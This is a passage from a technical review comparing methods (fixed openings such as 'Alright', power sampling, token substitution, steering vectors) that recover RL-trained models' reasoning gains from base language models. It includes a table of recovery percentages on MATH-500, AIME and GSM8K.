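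Wang and colleagues normally set a length limit of 31,744 tokens, nearly four times that of Zhang and colleagues. When they tested Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500 with a limit of 7,168 tokens, the opening still raised accuracy from 41.8% to 76.5%, so a short limit evidently doesn't remove the effect on problems of that difficulty. The effect under a short limit remains untested on AIME, where good solutions are longer.

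**Choice of opening.** Zhang and colleagues took their opening, "Alright", from the RL-trained model, while Wang and colleagues searched for one using only the base model. Their search also selected "Alright" for Qwen3-14B. For Qwen3-4B, with a similar prompt, it selected "To determine", and "Alright" was not among the 20 candidates. The smaller model may associate "Alright" less strongly with careful reasoning. Running a search within Zhang and colleagues' protocol would show whether a better opening exists for Qwen3-4B.

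The best-supported explanations are the baseline and the strength of the RL-trained model. They don't make either study's percentage wrong, but they do make it unsafe to quote either percentage as a general figure for how much an opening recovers.

### Recovery across the studies

The table below gives the main results for each method. "Target" is the trained model whose gain the method is meant to recover. Where two baselines are available, the table gives both results.

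| Method and study | Taken from a trained model | Base model and target | Benchmark | Recovery | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching over first tokens (Wang and Zhou) | Nothing | PaLM-2 Large, instruction-tuned | GSM8K | 86% | Ten responses instead of one |
| Fixed opening (Wang and colleagues) | Nothing | Olmo-3-7B, RL | MATH-500; AIME 2024, 2025 | 109%; 49%, 60% | Responses about 1.4 times as long on MATH-500 |
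| Fixed opening (Wang and colleagues) | Nothing | Qwen3-14B, RL | MATH-500; AIME 2024, 2025 | 99%; 121%, 96% | Responses about twice as long on MATH-500 |
| "Alright" (Zhang and colleagues) | One word | Qwen3-4B, RL | AIME 2022–2025 | 35% | Only any added length |
| Power sampling (Karan and Du) | Nothing | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RL | MATH-500 | 87% (ordinary sampling), 61% (low temperature) | About 9 to 12 times as many tokens |
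| Power sampling (Zhang and colleagues) | Nothing | Qwen3-4B, RL | MATH-500; AIME 2022–2025 | 18%; 11% (ordinary sampling) or none (greedy) | Roughly 20 times as many tokens on AIME |
| Appended "wait" (Zhu and colleagues) | Nothing | Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, distilled | MATH-500 | 3% to 4% | About three times as many tokens |
| "Wait" and "Re" rules (Zhang and colleagues) | Words and triggers | Qwen3-4B, RL | AIME 2022–2025 | Negative | Little |
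| Base model's top token at disagreements, after "Alright" (Zhang and colleagues) | One word and the positions | Qwen3-4B, RL | AIME 2022–2025 | 51% | Second model at every token |
| RL-REPLACE (Zhang and colleagues) | About 4% of tokens | Qwen3-4B, RL | AIME 2022–2025; MATH-500 | 90.5%; 107% | Second model at every token |
| Cross-sampling (*Sparse but Critical*) | About 4% or 8% of tokens | Qwen2.5-32B, SimpleRL or DAPO | AIME 2024 | At least 97% | Second model until the last substitution |
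| Greedy oracle (Akgül and colleagues) | 1% to 4% of tokens | Four Qwen pairs, RL | MATH-500 | 100% | Second model at every token |
| Hybrid with steering (Venhoff and colleagues) | Positions, kinds of step and trained vectors | Four Qwen2.5 pairs, RL | GSM8K; MATH-500 | 71% to 94%; 50% to 95% | Second model at every token, plus training the vectors |
| Hybrid with steering (Venhoff and colleagues) | The same | Four pairs, distilled | GSM8K; MATH-500 | −3% to 32%; 1% to 18% | The same |
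| One constant vector (Sinii and colleagues) | A vector trained with RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RL | Six mathematics benchmarks | 87% (sampled), 81% (greedy) | RL beforehand, almost none during generation |

The AIME rows from Zhang and colleagues are comparable with one another, apart from small differences in how they ran power sampling. Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. The greedy oracle's 100% follows from its design, and branching had a far easier target than the methods compared with RL. Distilled targets are harder to match because those models learned from a stronger teacher.

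Steering is the hardest method to compare with the others. Venhoff and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens and used no AIME problems, so their results cannot be compared with the 90.5% for RL-REPLACE. Running their hybrid on Zhang and colleagues' 120 problems would show how much of that 90.5% remains when the hybrid steers the base model toward a kind of step instead of giving it a token.
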